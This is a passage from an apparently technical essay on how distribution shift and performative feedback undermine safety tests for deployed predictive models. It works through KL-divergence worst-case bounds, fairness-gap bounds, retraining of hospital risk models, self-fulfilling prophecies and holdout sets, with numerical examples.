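The robust models did better in the worst cities, and Blanchet and colleagues report that their average scores were comparable to the ordinary model's.

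But part of this improvement may come from the scoring method. To score a model that sends the fourth letter, the researchers could use only the one voter in nine who received it, each with a weight of 9. Voters who received nothing got a weight of only 1.8. In a city of average size, with about 1,780 voters, the standard error is therefore about 3.4 points for a model that sends everyone the fourth letter and 1.5 points for one that sends nothing. With a large radius, the robust trees send most voters nothing, so their scores would vary less between cities even if all the cities were alike.

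### The worst-case formula

Blanchet and colleagues measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the probability of a kind of record in the recorded distribution P, and q is its probability in a future distribution Q, the divergence is

D(Q‖P) = Σ q·ln(q/p),

where the sum runs over all kinds of record. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The ε in this section is a limit on this divergence, whereas in the loan example it was a limit on how far average savings could move.

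There are infinitely many distributions within the radius, so an algorithm can't check them one by one. A result from optimisation theory called duality reduces the problem to finding a single positive number λ. For a harm H, the formula is

largest average of H under any Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ε = min over λ > 0 of { λ·ln E under P [ e^(H/λ) ] + λ·ε }.

Blanchet and colleagues state the equivalent formula for the smallest average reward. The right-hand side uses only the recorded distribution, so the analyst can estimate it from old records. If the records come from a baseline β, each term e^(H/λ) also gets the usual weight π/β.

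Suppose a model has caused a harm in 5 percent of recorded cases, and H is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.0207, the minimum is at λ = 1.338, and the formula gives

1.338 × ln(0.95 + 0.05 × e^(1/1.338)) + 1.338 × 0.0207 = 0.072 + 0.028 = 0.10.

The harm rate can therefore double from 5 to 10 percent within a divergence of only about 0.021, since 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) = 0.0207. In the worst distribution, each harmful case has twice its original weight and each harmless case has 0.947 times its original weight.

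A change from 50 to 60 percent has almost the same divergence, 0.020. So a shift that changes the rate of a common outcome only modestly can multiply the rate of a rare harm. The next table gives the worst rate for other radii, starting from the same 5 percent.

| Radius ε | Worst harm rate, % |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 8.4 |
| 0.0207 | 10.0 |
| 0.05 | 13.2 |
| 0.1 | 17.3 |
| 0.2 | 23.6 |

The formula also explains why the robust trees send so few letters. Suppose turnout equals the cost of each option, so sending nothing and sending the fourth letter both score zero in the recorded conditions. Within a radius of 0.2, turnout without a letter could fall from 30 to 5.0 percent, a score of −25.0 points. With the fourth letter, it could fall from 38 to 10.1 percent, a score of −27.9. Turnout varies more with the letter, so its worst-case score is lower. Robust training favors options with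 predictable results, which here means sending no letter.

### From a worst-case score to a safety test

The voter experiment searches for the model with the best worst-case score. It has no safety constraint and never returns No Solution Found, but an organisation can add the worst-case formula to a safety test. For a harm rate, the organisation first computes the usual upper confidence bound, then finds the worst rate within the radius of that bound. A higher recorded rate always gives a higher worst rate, so the resulting bound holds for all the distributions at once with probability at least 1 − δ, as with Shifty's intervals for group shares.

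If 5 percent of 1,000 test records show the harm, the t-test gives an upper bound of 6.1 percent for δ = 0.05. A shift within a radius of 0.0207 could then raise the rate to 11.6 percent. With 10,000 records, the two figures are 5.4 and 10.5 percent. With unlimited records, the sampling error disappears but the allowance for shift remains, so the figures are 5.0 and 10.0 percent.

### Protecting against concept shift alone

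The radius in the voter experiment covers any combination of changes in who the voters are and how they respond. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, argue that guarding against both is often too cautious. An organisation can usually see and correct for a change in the mix of people before any outcomes are known, but not a change in how people respond. The paper therefore holds the mix fixed and guards only against concept shift, which it calls concept drift.

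Their argument uses the fact that the KL divergence between two joint distributions equals the divergence between the mixes of people plus the average divergence between the outcomes for each kind of person. If the mix can't change, the joint distributions within a radius of ε include many that can't occur.

Suppose 90 percent of a bank's applicants are low-risk, with a 1 percent rate of some harm, and the other 10 percent are high-risk, with a rate of 41 percent. The overall rate is 5 percent. Under the worst joint shift of size at most 0.0207, the high-risk share grows to 13.8 percent and the rates in the two groups rise to 2.1 and 59.5 percent, which brings the overall rate to 10 percent. If the bank rules out a change in the mix of applicants, the worst overall rate is lower.

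| What may change | How the limit of 0.0207 applies | Worst overall rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Mix and consequences | To the total divergence | 10.0 |
| Consequences only | To the average over applicants | 8.9 |
| Consequences only | To each kind of applicant separately | 8.4 |

Wang and colleagues use the limit in the last row. It gives the lowest worst rate, but partly because it excludes changes that affect some people far more than others. If a recession mainly hurts high-risk applicants, the average divergence could stay within the limit while the divergence for that group exceeds it.

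The method is harder to compute than the joint version because the best λ differs from person to person. Wang and colleagues estimate it as a smooth function of a person's features. They divide the records into at least three parts and never score a model on the records they used to estimate these functions. They also correct for errors in the estimated functions, so the error in the final score shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, even though the estimated functions converge more slowly.

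They compared their method with a version of Blanchet and colleagues' algorithm on simulated data with five features and three possible actions. The scores below are for models trained on 19,500 records and evaluated under the worst concept shift of the given size. Higher scores are better.

| Radius ε | Trained for concept shift only | Trained for joint shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.231 | 0.066 |
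| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.022 |

This comparison favours the new method, because that method is designed to maximise the score being compared. In a second test, the researchers drew 100 data sets with random concept shifts of size 0.1 and recorded each model's lowest average. The scores were 0.217 and 0.202, so the new method's advantage shrank from 0.106 to 0.015. Unnecessary protection still lowered the score, but by much less when the shifts were random than when they were chosen to be as harmful as possible.

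The researchers also used data from a French experiment in which unemployed people received intensive counselling from either a public agency or private ones. The model chooses between the two to maximise re-employment within six months. Their method again had higher worst-case scores, which they published only as a graph. They calculated both methods' scores from the experiment's records, so the result doesn't show how well either method would have worked for later job-seekers.

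Whether an organisation should use the narrower protection depends on how confident it is about the mix. A bank that doesn't yet know the mix could combine the interval method from Shifty with a radius for the consequences, or release the model and check the mix in the first few weeks. The consequences need the protection more, because old data may reveal little about them. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes this point about tabular data, the kind that banks and universities keep, and adds that most research has dealt with covariate shift instead.

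### How far a fairness gap can widen

A fairness constraint often limits the difference between two groups, and that difference can grow even if neither group changes much. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derived upper bounds on this growth for a trained classifier, with a separate limit on how far each group can shift.

One of their bounds concerns demographic parity under covariate shift. Let r be the share of a group that the classifier accepts. For each kind of person in the group, divide the new probability of meeting such a person by the old one, and let V be the variance of this ratio in the old data. Then

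new gap ≤ old gap + √( r_A·(1 − r_A)·V_A ) + √( r_B·(1 − r_B)·V_B ).

The change in a group's acceptance rate equals the covariance between the ratio and the classifier's decisions. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which gives one square root for each group. The bound adds the two square roots because one group's rate might rise while the other's falls.

If a bank accepts 40 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, and V is 0.01 in both, the square roots are 0.049 and 0.046, so the gap could grow from 10 to 19.5 points. A variance of 0.01 is a modest change, in which a typical kind of person becomes about 10 percent more or less common.

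Another bound covers label shift, in which the share of people with a positive label changes but the distribution of features within each label stays the same. Suppose a classifier accepts 80 percent of people who would repay and 20 percent of those who would not. If the share who would repay rises by 5 points in a group, the group's acceptance rate rises by 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 points. If the share rises by 5 points in one group and falls by 5 in the other, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates can grow by 6 points. A more accurate classifier has a larger difference between the rates at which it accepts repayers and non-repayers, so its gap is more sensitive to this kind of shift, while a classifier that accepts people at random is unaffected.

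### Income predictions from 2014 used in 2018

Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on 1,599,229 records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the gap was the difference between the acceptance rates of women and men. In one set of tests, the researchers trained a classifier on a state's 2014 data and used it on the same state's 2018 data. In another, they used a classifier trained on one state's data on another state's data from the same year.

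They first estimated which parts of the data had shifted. Race, sex, working hours and type of employer shifted much more between states than the income label did. Race, for example, scored 0.26 on their measure, compared with 0.0001 for the label. Over time, the label shifted most, with a score of 0.1, while every feature scored below 0.01.

This contrast matters because organisations usually use a replacement model at a later time rather than in another place. A method that corrects only for who applies would miss most of the change between 2014 and 2018. One likely reason for the change is that wages rose while the cut-off stayed at $50,000, so people with the same job and working hours were more likely to exceed it. If so, part of the shift was a concept shift, and the assumption behind the label-shift bound was only roughly true.

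For the 2018 data, the bound exceeded the actual increase in the gap but was of the same order of magnitude. For shifts between states, the bound on demographic parity was useful only for some of the classifiers' cut-offs. Chen and colleagues published these results only as graphs. The bounds require the size of the shift as an input, so a bank that trained a classifier in 2014 would have had to guess how much incomes would change by 2018.

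### Prediction sets with an allowance for shift

A related method accounts for shift when guaranteeing a model's predictions instead of a safety constraint. Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible answers, and guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. It uses past cases to decide how large the sets should be, so the ordinary guarantee fails if future cases are different. Cauchois and others (2020) proposed a robust version. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) describes it as controlling the worst-case coverage for a family of divergences that includes KL.

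The figures from the harm example also apply here, because a set either contains the true answer or misses it. To miss at most 10 percent of answers under any shift within a radius of 0.0207, the sets must miss at most 5 percent in the recorded data. For a radius of 0.2, they may miss only about 0.55 percent. The sets could then be too large to help anyone make a decision. For instance, if a model predicts whether a borrower will repay, a set that contains both "yes" and "no" is always right but gives the lender no information.

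### Choosing the radius

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody knows the right radius ε. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work and of robust methods in general. A radius that is too small gives negligible protection, while one that is too large makes the model avoid every option with uncertain results, as the most cautious voter models did. Blanchet and colleagues call the choice "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure", but they suggest two ways to make it.

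One way to choose the size of the shift is to measure past shifts. In the voter mailing study, the training cities were divided at random into groups of 80 and 20 percent, and the divergence between the two groups was estimated. This was repeated 100 times, and about 90 percent of the estimates were below 0.2. A bank could do the same with earlier years instead of cities.

A radius of 0.2 would be very demanding in the earlier example, because it would let the rate of harm rise from 5 percent to 23.6 percent. Estimates of the divergence can be this large partly because they include changes in every recorded feature, relevant or not. If a bank records whether people apply by phone, and the share who do rises from 20 to 50 percent, that change alone adds 0.22 to the divergence, even if phone applicants fare no differently. The bank can avoid this problem by measuring only the change in the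 distribution of H, because the worst-case average depends only on that distribution. But if H is a delayed impact, the latest estimate will be years old.

The divergence also grows faster than the time between recording and use. If a harm rate rises from 5 percent by half a point a year, the divergence is 0.00026 after one year. After four years, when the rate is 7 percent, it is 0.0038, or about 15 times as large. A bank whose certificate has to last four years should therefore compare records that are four years apart, because multiplying the one-year figure by four would give a radius that is much too small.

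Setting the radius from past shifts, however carefully they are measured, assumes that future shifts will be no larger. This is weaker than assuming no change, but it is still a form of stationarity. For example, a bank that set its radius using records from calm years would not have been prepared for a financial crisis.

The other suggestion is to treat robustness as insurance. The analyst computes the best worst-case score for a range of radii and plots how it falls as the radius ε grows. The organisation decides how much of the score it is willing to give up and chooses the largest radius within that limit. This makes the trade-off clear, but the limit does not depend on how much the world is likely to change. The method also suits a goal such as profit better than a safety constraint, where the question is how much protection people need.

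### The smallest shift that breaks a constraint

An analyst can avoid choosing a radius in advance by asking how large a shift it would take to violate the constraint. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) defines a system's stability as the smallest change that pushes its performance past an acceptable limit. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes such measures as easier to interpret than worst-case scores, because the user specifies only what performance is acceptable.

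Gupta and Rothenhäusler express a similar idea as a number between 0 and 1, the s-value. They apply it to any statistic whose sign matters, such as the average effect of a treatment. If D is the smallest KL divergence that brings the statistic to zero, then s = e^(−D). A value near 1 means that a tiny shift could reverse the finding. When the statistic is the average of a measurement Z, they show that

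s = min over λ of E[ e^(λZ) ],

which again requires a search over only one number.

For a safety constraint, Z can be H − τ. If the recorded harm rate is 5 percent and the limit is 10 percent, the smallest shift that would break the constraint is 0.0207, so s = 0.98. Sampling error reduces the size of shift under which the organisation can be confident that the constraint still holds. With 1,000 records and an upper bound of 6.1 percent on the harm rate, that size is only 0.011.

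Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest, from experience, treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, although they add that the threshold should depend on the shifts one expects. A threshold of 0.6 would be a poor choice here because almost every constraint on a rare harm would count as unstable. With a limit of 10 percent, the recorded harm rate would have to be about 0.02 percent to bring the s-value down to 0.6.

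The measure is more useful for identifying which kind of shift is dangerous. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define directional s-values, which let the distribution of only one variable change while the conditional distribution of the others given that variable stays fixed. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with nearly identical regression lines and the same p-value for the slope, 0.002. In the first set, a general shift can reduce the slope to zero (s = 0.465), but a change in the distribution of the explanatory variable alone cannot (s = 0). In the second, changing that distribution alone is as effective as a general shift (s = 0.63 for both).

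The bank with two kinds of applicants can make the same comparison. The table shows the smallest shifts that would raise its overall harm rate from 5 to 10 percent.

| What changes | Smallest breaking divergence | What the shift would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Mix and consequences | 0.021 | High-risk share rises from 10 to 13.8%; harm rates rise from 1 to 2.1% and from 41 to 59.5% |
| Consequences only | 0.033 | Harm rates rise from 1 to 3.3% and from 41 to 70% |
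| Mix only | 0.067 | High-risk share rises from 10 to 22.5% |

The last column is probably more helpful to a bank than the divergence, because a manager can judge whether the high-risk share might more than double, but few people know whether 0.067 is large. Someone still has to make that judgement, so the smallest breaking shift only lets the organisation postpone the difficult choice of a radius until it can see what depends on it. The organisation can also compare two candidates without a radius, since the one with the larger breaking shift is safer by this measure.

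Estimating the breaking shift has its own difficulties. Namkoong and colleagues prove that it takes more data to estimate stability against a severe decline than against a mild one. The KL divergence also allows only for changes in how common the recorded outcomes are. If no borrower in the records ever went into debt, a future in which some do has infinite divergence from the records, so no radius includes it. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) addresses this by letting both the recorded values and their frequencies change, with a separate penalty for each. Blanchet and colleagues considered a distance of this kind for choosing between treatments, but left it for future work. If a person's features change, the model may choose a different treatment for them, and the records don't show what that treatment would have done.

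## Hospital risk models retrained on data that earlier models had changed

A radius limits the size of a shift, whatever its cause. In hospitals, the deployed baseline often causes the shift. A risk model warns clinicians that a patient is in danger, they treat the patient, and the treatment prevents the event. The medical record then shows dangerous test results followed by a good outcome. A model trained on enough of these records will treat those results as a sign of low risk.

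Suppose 40 percent of patients with a certain pattern of blood results die without extra care. The baseline model flags them all for extra care, which halves their risk, so the recorded death rate is 20 percent. A model trained on these records will predict a 20 percent risk. If the hospital flags only patients with a predicted risk above 30 percent, it will stop flagging this group after the update, and their death rate will return to 40 percent.

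A safety test can fail in the same way. Suppose the hospital requires that at most 25 percent of unflagged patients of this kind die. If the test treats the recorded deaths as fixed labels, like the grades in the Brazilian student data, the t-test gives an upper bound of 22.1 percent on the death rate and the replacement passes. Importance weights would have revealed the problem here, because the baseline flagged every such patient. The support condition therefore fails, and the records cannot be used to evaluate the replacement.

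### Simulated retraining in two hospital systems

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this process with about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from five Mount Sinai facilities in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023.

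The researchers trained models to predict death or acute kidney injury, then changed some of the recorded outcomes as if clinicians had acted on the predictions. At an effective intervention rate of 5 percent, they changed the outcome to "no event" for 5 percent of the patients whom the model had correctly flagged. They tried rates up to 75 percent and set each model's cut-off to catch 90 percent of events.

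The study simulated three situations. In the first, a hospital retrains a mortality model on data collected while that model was in use. In the second, it builds a mortality model after using a kidney injury model, which has also prevented some deaths by helping to prevent kidney injury. In the third, it uses both models at once, and acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition enough to make the other out of date. The table gives the losses in the published version, as reported in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model leaves unflagged, and effective accuracy is the share of predictions that are both correct and still valid.

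| Situation | Measure | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once | Specificity | 9–39% |
| Building a mortality model after using a kidney model | Specificity | 8–15% |
| Using both models at once | Effective accuracy | 1–28% |

In the preprint, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one round of retraining at the lowest intervention rate, so false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who did not die. This drop was unusually large; the average loss over all rounds at that rate was 20 percent. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Most of the decline came in the first two or three rounds, after which performance levelled off.

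Neglect may partly explain why so few interventions did so much damage. In the simulation, 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly classified as safe have the event because clinicians pay them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model has a specificity of 0.6. At the lowest intervention rate, treatment saves four or five of the 90 patients flagged correctly, while about five of the 540 classified as safe die from neglect. These extra deaths occur among people who look healthy, so a model has to flag many more healthy-looking patients to catch 90 percent of deaths. Neglect would also explain why a tenfold increase in effective interventions raised the average loss only from 20 to 31 percent. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does harm even without neglect, but their main figures include it.

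Leaving a model unchanged is not safe either, because patients and medical practice also change for other reasons. During the first wave of Covid-19, one hospital had to switch off its sepsis alerts. In *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Eskenazi quotes Vaid as saying that the findings also apply to predictive models outside health care.

### When repeated retraining settles

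*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of models that change their own data. It uses θ for a model's adjustable settings and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from deploying the model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

An example from *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the theory. A patient has a 50 percent risk of some event without treatment and a 10 percent risk with it. Suppose clinicians treat such patients with a probability equal to the risk score, so that the event rate is 0.5 − 0.4 × score. If the hospital replaces the score with the latest event rate at each update, the results are as follows.

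| Round | Score in use, % | Resulting event rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
| 3 | 38.0 | 34.8 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| After many rounds | 35.7 | 35.7 |

At 35.7 percent, the score matches the event rate that it causes, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the data do not react too strongly to the model. The data are ε-sensitive if

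distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

for any two models. They measure the distance between distributions by how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the difference between the two rates. In the example, changing the score by 10 points changes the event rate by 4, so ε = 0.4.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < K/S, where K measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum and S measures how quickly its slope changes when the model or the data change. When K is large, a small change in the data moves the best model only slightly. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εS/K. For squared error, K and S are both 2, so each round multiplies the distance by 0.4. In the table, it falls from 14.3 points to 5.7, then to 2.3 and 0.9.

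Without this condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose clinicians instead treat every patient of this kind when the score is above 40 percent and none when it is lower. If the model predicts 50 percent, clinicians treat everyone and the event rate falls to 10 percent. The next model predicts 10 percent, so clinicians treat nobody and the rate returns to 50 percent, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Hospitals often use cut-offs like this, but in a population with a wide range of scores, a small change in the model moves only a few patients across the cut-off, so the overall response may still be gradual.

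The theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, so it doesn't account for changes from outside the system. With finite data, retraining only gets close to the stable model, and the number of records the theorem requires grows exponentially with the number of features.

### A stable model can be a bad one

In the example, the original score of 50 percent correctly estimates untreated risk, and using it leads to an event rate of 30 percent. The stable score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that predicted and observed rates agree, but using it leads to an event rate of 35.7 percent because fewer patients get treatment. Retraining until the model stops changing therefore causes almost six more events per 100 patients.

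Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces. They prove that the two are close when ε is small and the loss curves sharply enough. This is reassuring only if the loss measures what matters. In the example, if the loss is squared prediction error, the optimal score is 38.9 percent, which is near the stable score. Both are well below the untreated risk because neither criterion includes the number of patients who have the event.

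Stability can also be a poor guide to prediction error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model converge to the model with the largest performative loss, which is the loss on the data that result from deploying the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any algorithm that updates its model as data arrive leads to stability if its average shortfall from the best fixed model shrinks to zero. Many learning algorithms meet this condition, so organisations are likely to reach stable models without trying to. The fact that a model no longer changes when retrained is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

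### Accurate predictions that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a harmful model can even seem to improve after release. They imagine a medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds an accurate model of six-month survival from tumour growth and keeps treating only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients whom it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted.

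van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, stays the same or rises after release. They prove when this happens in a simple setting with two kinds of patients. Before release, clinicians treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome exceeds a cut-off, and the mix of patients does not change.

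If the outcome is survival and treatment never reduces survival in either group, the model is self-fulfilling. It is harmful if clinicians withdraw treatment from a group that benefited from it. The model is therefore both self-fulfilling and harmful when a hospital that used to treat everyone withdraws an effective treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on historical data, so high accuracy before release does not prevent this harm.

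The table compares such a case with one in which the model helps. Each case has two groups of equal size. The unaffected group has a 70 percent survival rate in the first row and a 10 percent heart attack rate in the second.

| Change in treatment | Rate in affected group | Overall rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated; now withheld from patients with poor prospects | Survival falls from 50 to 30% | Survival falls from 60 to 50% | Rises from 0.60 to 0.70 |
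| No one treated; now given to patients at high risk | Heart attacks fall from 40 to 20% | Heart attacks fall from 25 to 15% | Falls from 0.70 to 0.60 |

A hospital that judged these models by AUC would keep the harmful one and withdraw the helpful one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models even when treatment had similar effects in both groups. Their proofs do not cover models with many features or hospitals that already varied treatment between patients.

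Calibration is more informative in this case, because the harmful model predicts 50 percent survival for the affected group but only 30 percent survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before release stays calibrated only if it changes no one's treatment, or changes treatment only where the change has no effect. A calibration error could therefore mean that the model has helped or harmed patients, or that something else has changed.

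Retraining removes even this warning sign. The new model predicts 30 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy from them, and 30 percent survive. The model is now accurate, calibrated and stable, but its use still harms these patients.

### Why importance weights cannot correct for a new response

Importance weighting is valid only if a prediction has the same consequences whichever model makes it. This condition fails if clinicians respond differently to the new model, as with the loan officers described earlier.

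Suppose the baseline issues an alert for 30 percent of one kind of patient, and clinicians act on 80 percent of the alerts. Treatment lowers the risk of an event from 40 to 20 percent, and patients without an alert get no treatment. The event rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 percent after an alert and 40 percent without one. A replacement would issue alerts for 90 percent of these patients, so the weighted estimate of its event rate is 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 40 = 25.6 percent.

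Clinicians who receive three times as many alerts may start to ignore them. If they act on only 40 percent, the event rate after an alert rises to 32 percent and the overall rate to 32.8 percent. A replacement certified to keep the rate below 30 percent would then violate the constraint, although the rate would still be lower than the baseline's 35.2 percent.

The estimate of 25.6 percent is correct as the rate to expect if the replacement made the prediction for one patient while the rest of the hospital kept using the baseline. The old records contain no examples of how clinicians behave when the replacement is used for all patients. More records from the baseline period or more randomness in the baseline's predictions would not help, because clinicians would still be responding to the baseline's overall pattern of alerts.

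In lending, applicants may also respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues simulated borrowers who change features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, without becoming any more likely to repay. The features applicants report then depend on the model that will score them, which also breaks the assumption that the mix of people stays the same.

### Recording the treatment

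Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record when clinicians act on a prediction. They tested two ways of using this information. The first gave the new model an extra feature marking patients whose predictions clinicians had acted on, and the second dropped those patients from the training data.

After retraining, these methods mostly restored the area under the precision–recall curve but not specificity. When the hospital built a second model, the methods helped to varying degrees at low intervention rates and made no noticeable difference at high ones. Models tended to rely too heavily on the extra feature. These results may also be optimistic, because the simulation provided a perfect record of who had acted on what.

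Dropping treated patients can introduce a new bias. For example, half the patients with a certain score might have a 60 percent risk without treatment and the other half a 20 percent risk, and clinicians might be able to tell them apart by signs the model does not use. If clinicians treat only the sicker half, the event rate among untreated patients is 20 percent, although the whole group's risk without treatment is 40 percent. For this reason, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using only untreated patients. They add that even when a hospital records every treatment, it is hard to know how much the score influenced each decision.

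Recording the treatment also helps separate its medical effect from clinicians' response to the score. The medical effect is more likely to stay the same when the hospital changes models. In the alert example, if clinicians act on a share r of the alerts, the replacement's event rate is 40 − 18r percent, which stays below 30 percent as long as they act on more than 56 percent of the alerts. The hospital can't learn the new r from old records, but it can measure it within days of release. This calculation is valid only if the estimated treatment effect is right, which again requires records of whatever else clinicians considered.

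### Withholding scores at random

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients whose clinicians do not see the score. These patients have access to all the usual treatments, and the hospital trains the next model only on their records. That model can then estimate risk under ordinary care, without the old model's effects.

The main example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Aspirin carries a slight risk, so clinicians use the score to decide who should get it. A model retrained on all pregnancies would underestimate the risk of pre-eclampsia for women whose high scores had led to treatment. In a holdout set, clinicians would decide about aspirin without the score.

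The holdout set must be large enough to train a good model, but its members lose the benefit of the current one. Suppose that 100,000 patients are involved and that having no score causes 20 avoidable events per 1,000 patients. A score trained on n held-out patients causes 20/n avoidable events per patient. The total is

0.02·n + (20/n)·(100,000 − n).

| Patients held out | Avoidable events in holdout set | Avoidable events among others | Total |
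|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 | 980 | 1,020 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| 30,000 | 600 | 47 | 647 |

The best holdout size is 10,000, or 10 percent of patients. With a million patients, it is about 32,000, or 3 percent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that when risks drift over time, well-chosen holdout sets and updates keep total harm growing only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. If the hospital either never updates the score or retrains it on all patients, harm grows at least in proportion to N. The proof assumes that harm depends on the score's squared error and that no single patient's loss is too great to accept.

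The ethical objection to a holdout set is that clinicians would withhold helpful information from some patients to benefit others. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept that this may violate the duty to act in each patient's interest. They argue that the same duty, applied to the whole population, favours a holdout set, because without one the score becomes less accurate for everyone.

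Asking for consent answers part of the objection, but volunteers are rarely representative, so a model trained on them may be least accurate for groups that seldom volunteer. Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random gives patients in the same place the same care but makes care depend on where they live. Chislett and colleagues add that consent would not justify exposing patients to serious harm.

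The argument about the population is persuasive where ordinary care works well and a missing score does little harm, as with tooth decay, an example Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention. It is much weaker for a model that predicts death in intensive care. In a clinical trial, doctors usually don't know which group will do better, whereas a holdout set is most useful when they already have good reason to think the score helps.

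A holdout set cannot certify a replacement, because it shows what happens without a score but not how clinicians will respond to a new one. It could also become contaminated if clinicians learn from the score which kinds of patients are at risk and apply this knowledge to patients without one. To find out whether a model improves outcomes, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which a randomly chosen group of caregivers has access to the model and the rest do not. Such a trial directly measures the effect of using the replacement, but it means using it on patients before anyone has shown that it is safe.

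### Modelling the response

An organisation could try to estimate how D(θ) changes with the model. Records from one baseline give D(θ) for only one model, so the organisation needs data from several models or a theory of how people respond. In the retraining example, a score of 50 percent led to an event rate of 30 percent, and a score of 30 percent led to a rate of 38 percent. A straight line through these two points gives a rate of 50 percent at a score of zero, which is the correct untreated risk.

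But if an outside change had raised the second rate by 4 points, the same calculation would give an untreated risk of 60 percent. If the response had a cut-off instead of being gradual, no straight line would fit. The OPEN method described earlier has a similar weakness because it requires decisions to keep changing the environment by the same rule.

van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest predicting each patient's outcome with and without treatment, instead of predicting the outcome under whatever care happens to be usual. Such a model would have shown that fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy. It can still be wrong if clinicians chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records.

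An upper limit on the response may be easier to justify than an exact model of it. If the outcome is yes or no and the data are ε-sensitive, the event rate can change by at most ε times the distance between the replacement and the baseline. With ε = 0.4, lowering the score from 50 to 30 percent can raise the event rate by at most 8 points, the same as the rise in the second round. The hospital could add this amount to the upper bound in its safety test.

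Keeping the new model close to the baseline therefore protects even a fixed threshold against performative shift, but not against shifts with other causes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a form of retraining that prevents large jumps between models. Many small updates can still lead to a bad stable model, and someone has to estimate ε for each setting.

### Groups that leave the data

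A deployed model can also change who remains in the records. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) study systems in which people leave if the model serves them badly. As a group shrinks, it has less influence on the next model, which then serves it worse. They prove that retraining can converge to a stable model under which the group has disappeared. In another example, the groups stay the same size, but people change their features to get a better decision, and the gap between the groups' losses grows.

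A model can look safer when a group it serves badly leaves. In the earlier university example, the error rate was 4 percent in group A and 12 percent in group B. If group B shrank from half the population to a tenth, the overall rate would fall from 8 to 4.8 percent, though the model would be no more accurate for either group. A separate constraint for each group avoids this mistake, but a group's constraint becomes harder to test as the group shrinks.

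Common fairness methods can prevent retraining from converging. Jin and colleagues give an example with distributionally robust training, which minimises the loss under the worst nearby mix of groups. The model estimates the average of two groups, whose values are +1 and −1. At first, the robust method gives more weight to the first group and estimates 0.2. This attracts more of that group, so the method then gives more weight to the second group and estimates −0.2. The estimate alternates between these two values indefinitely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists combining retraining with robust training as a way to protect under-represented groups while ensuring stability, but this example shows that the combination needs further conditions to guarantee stability.

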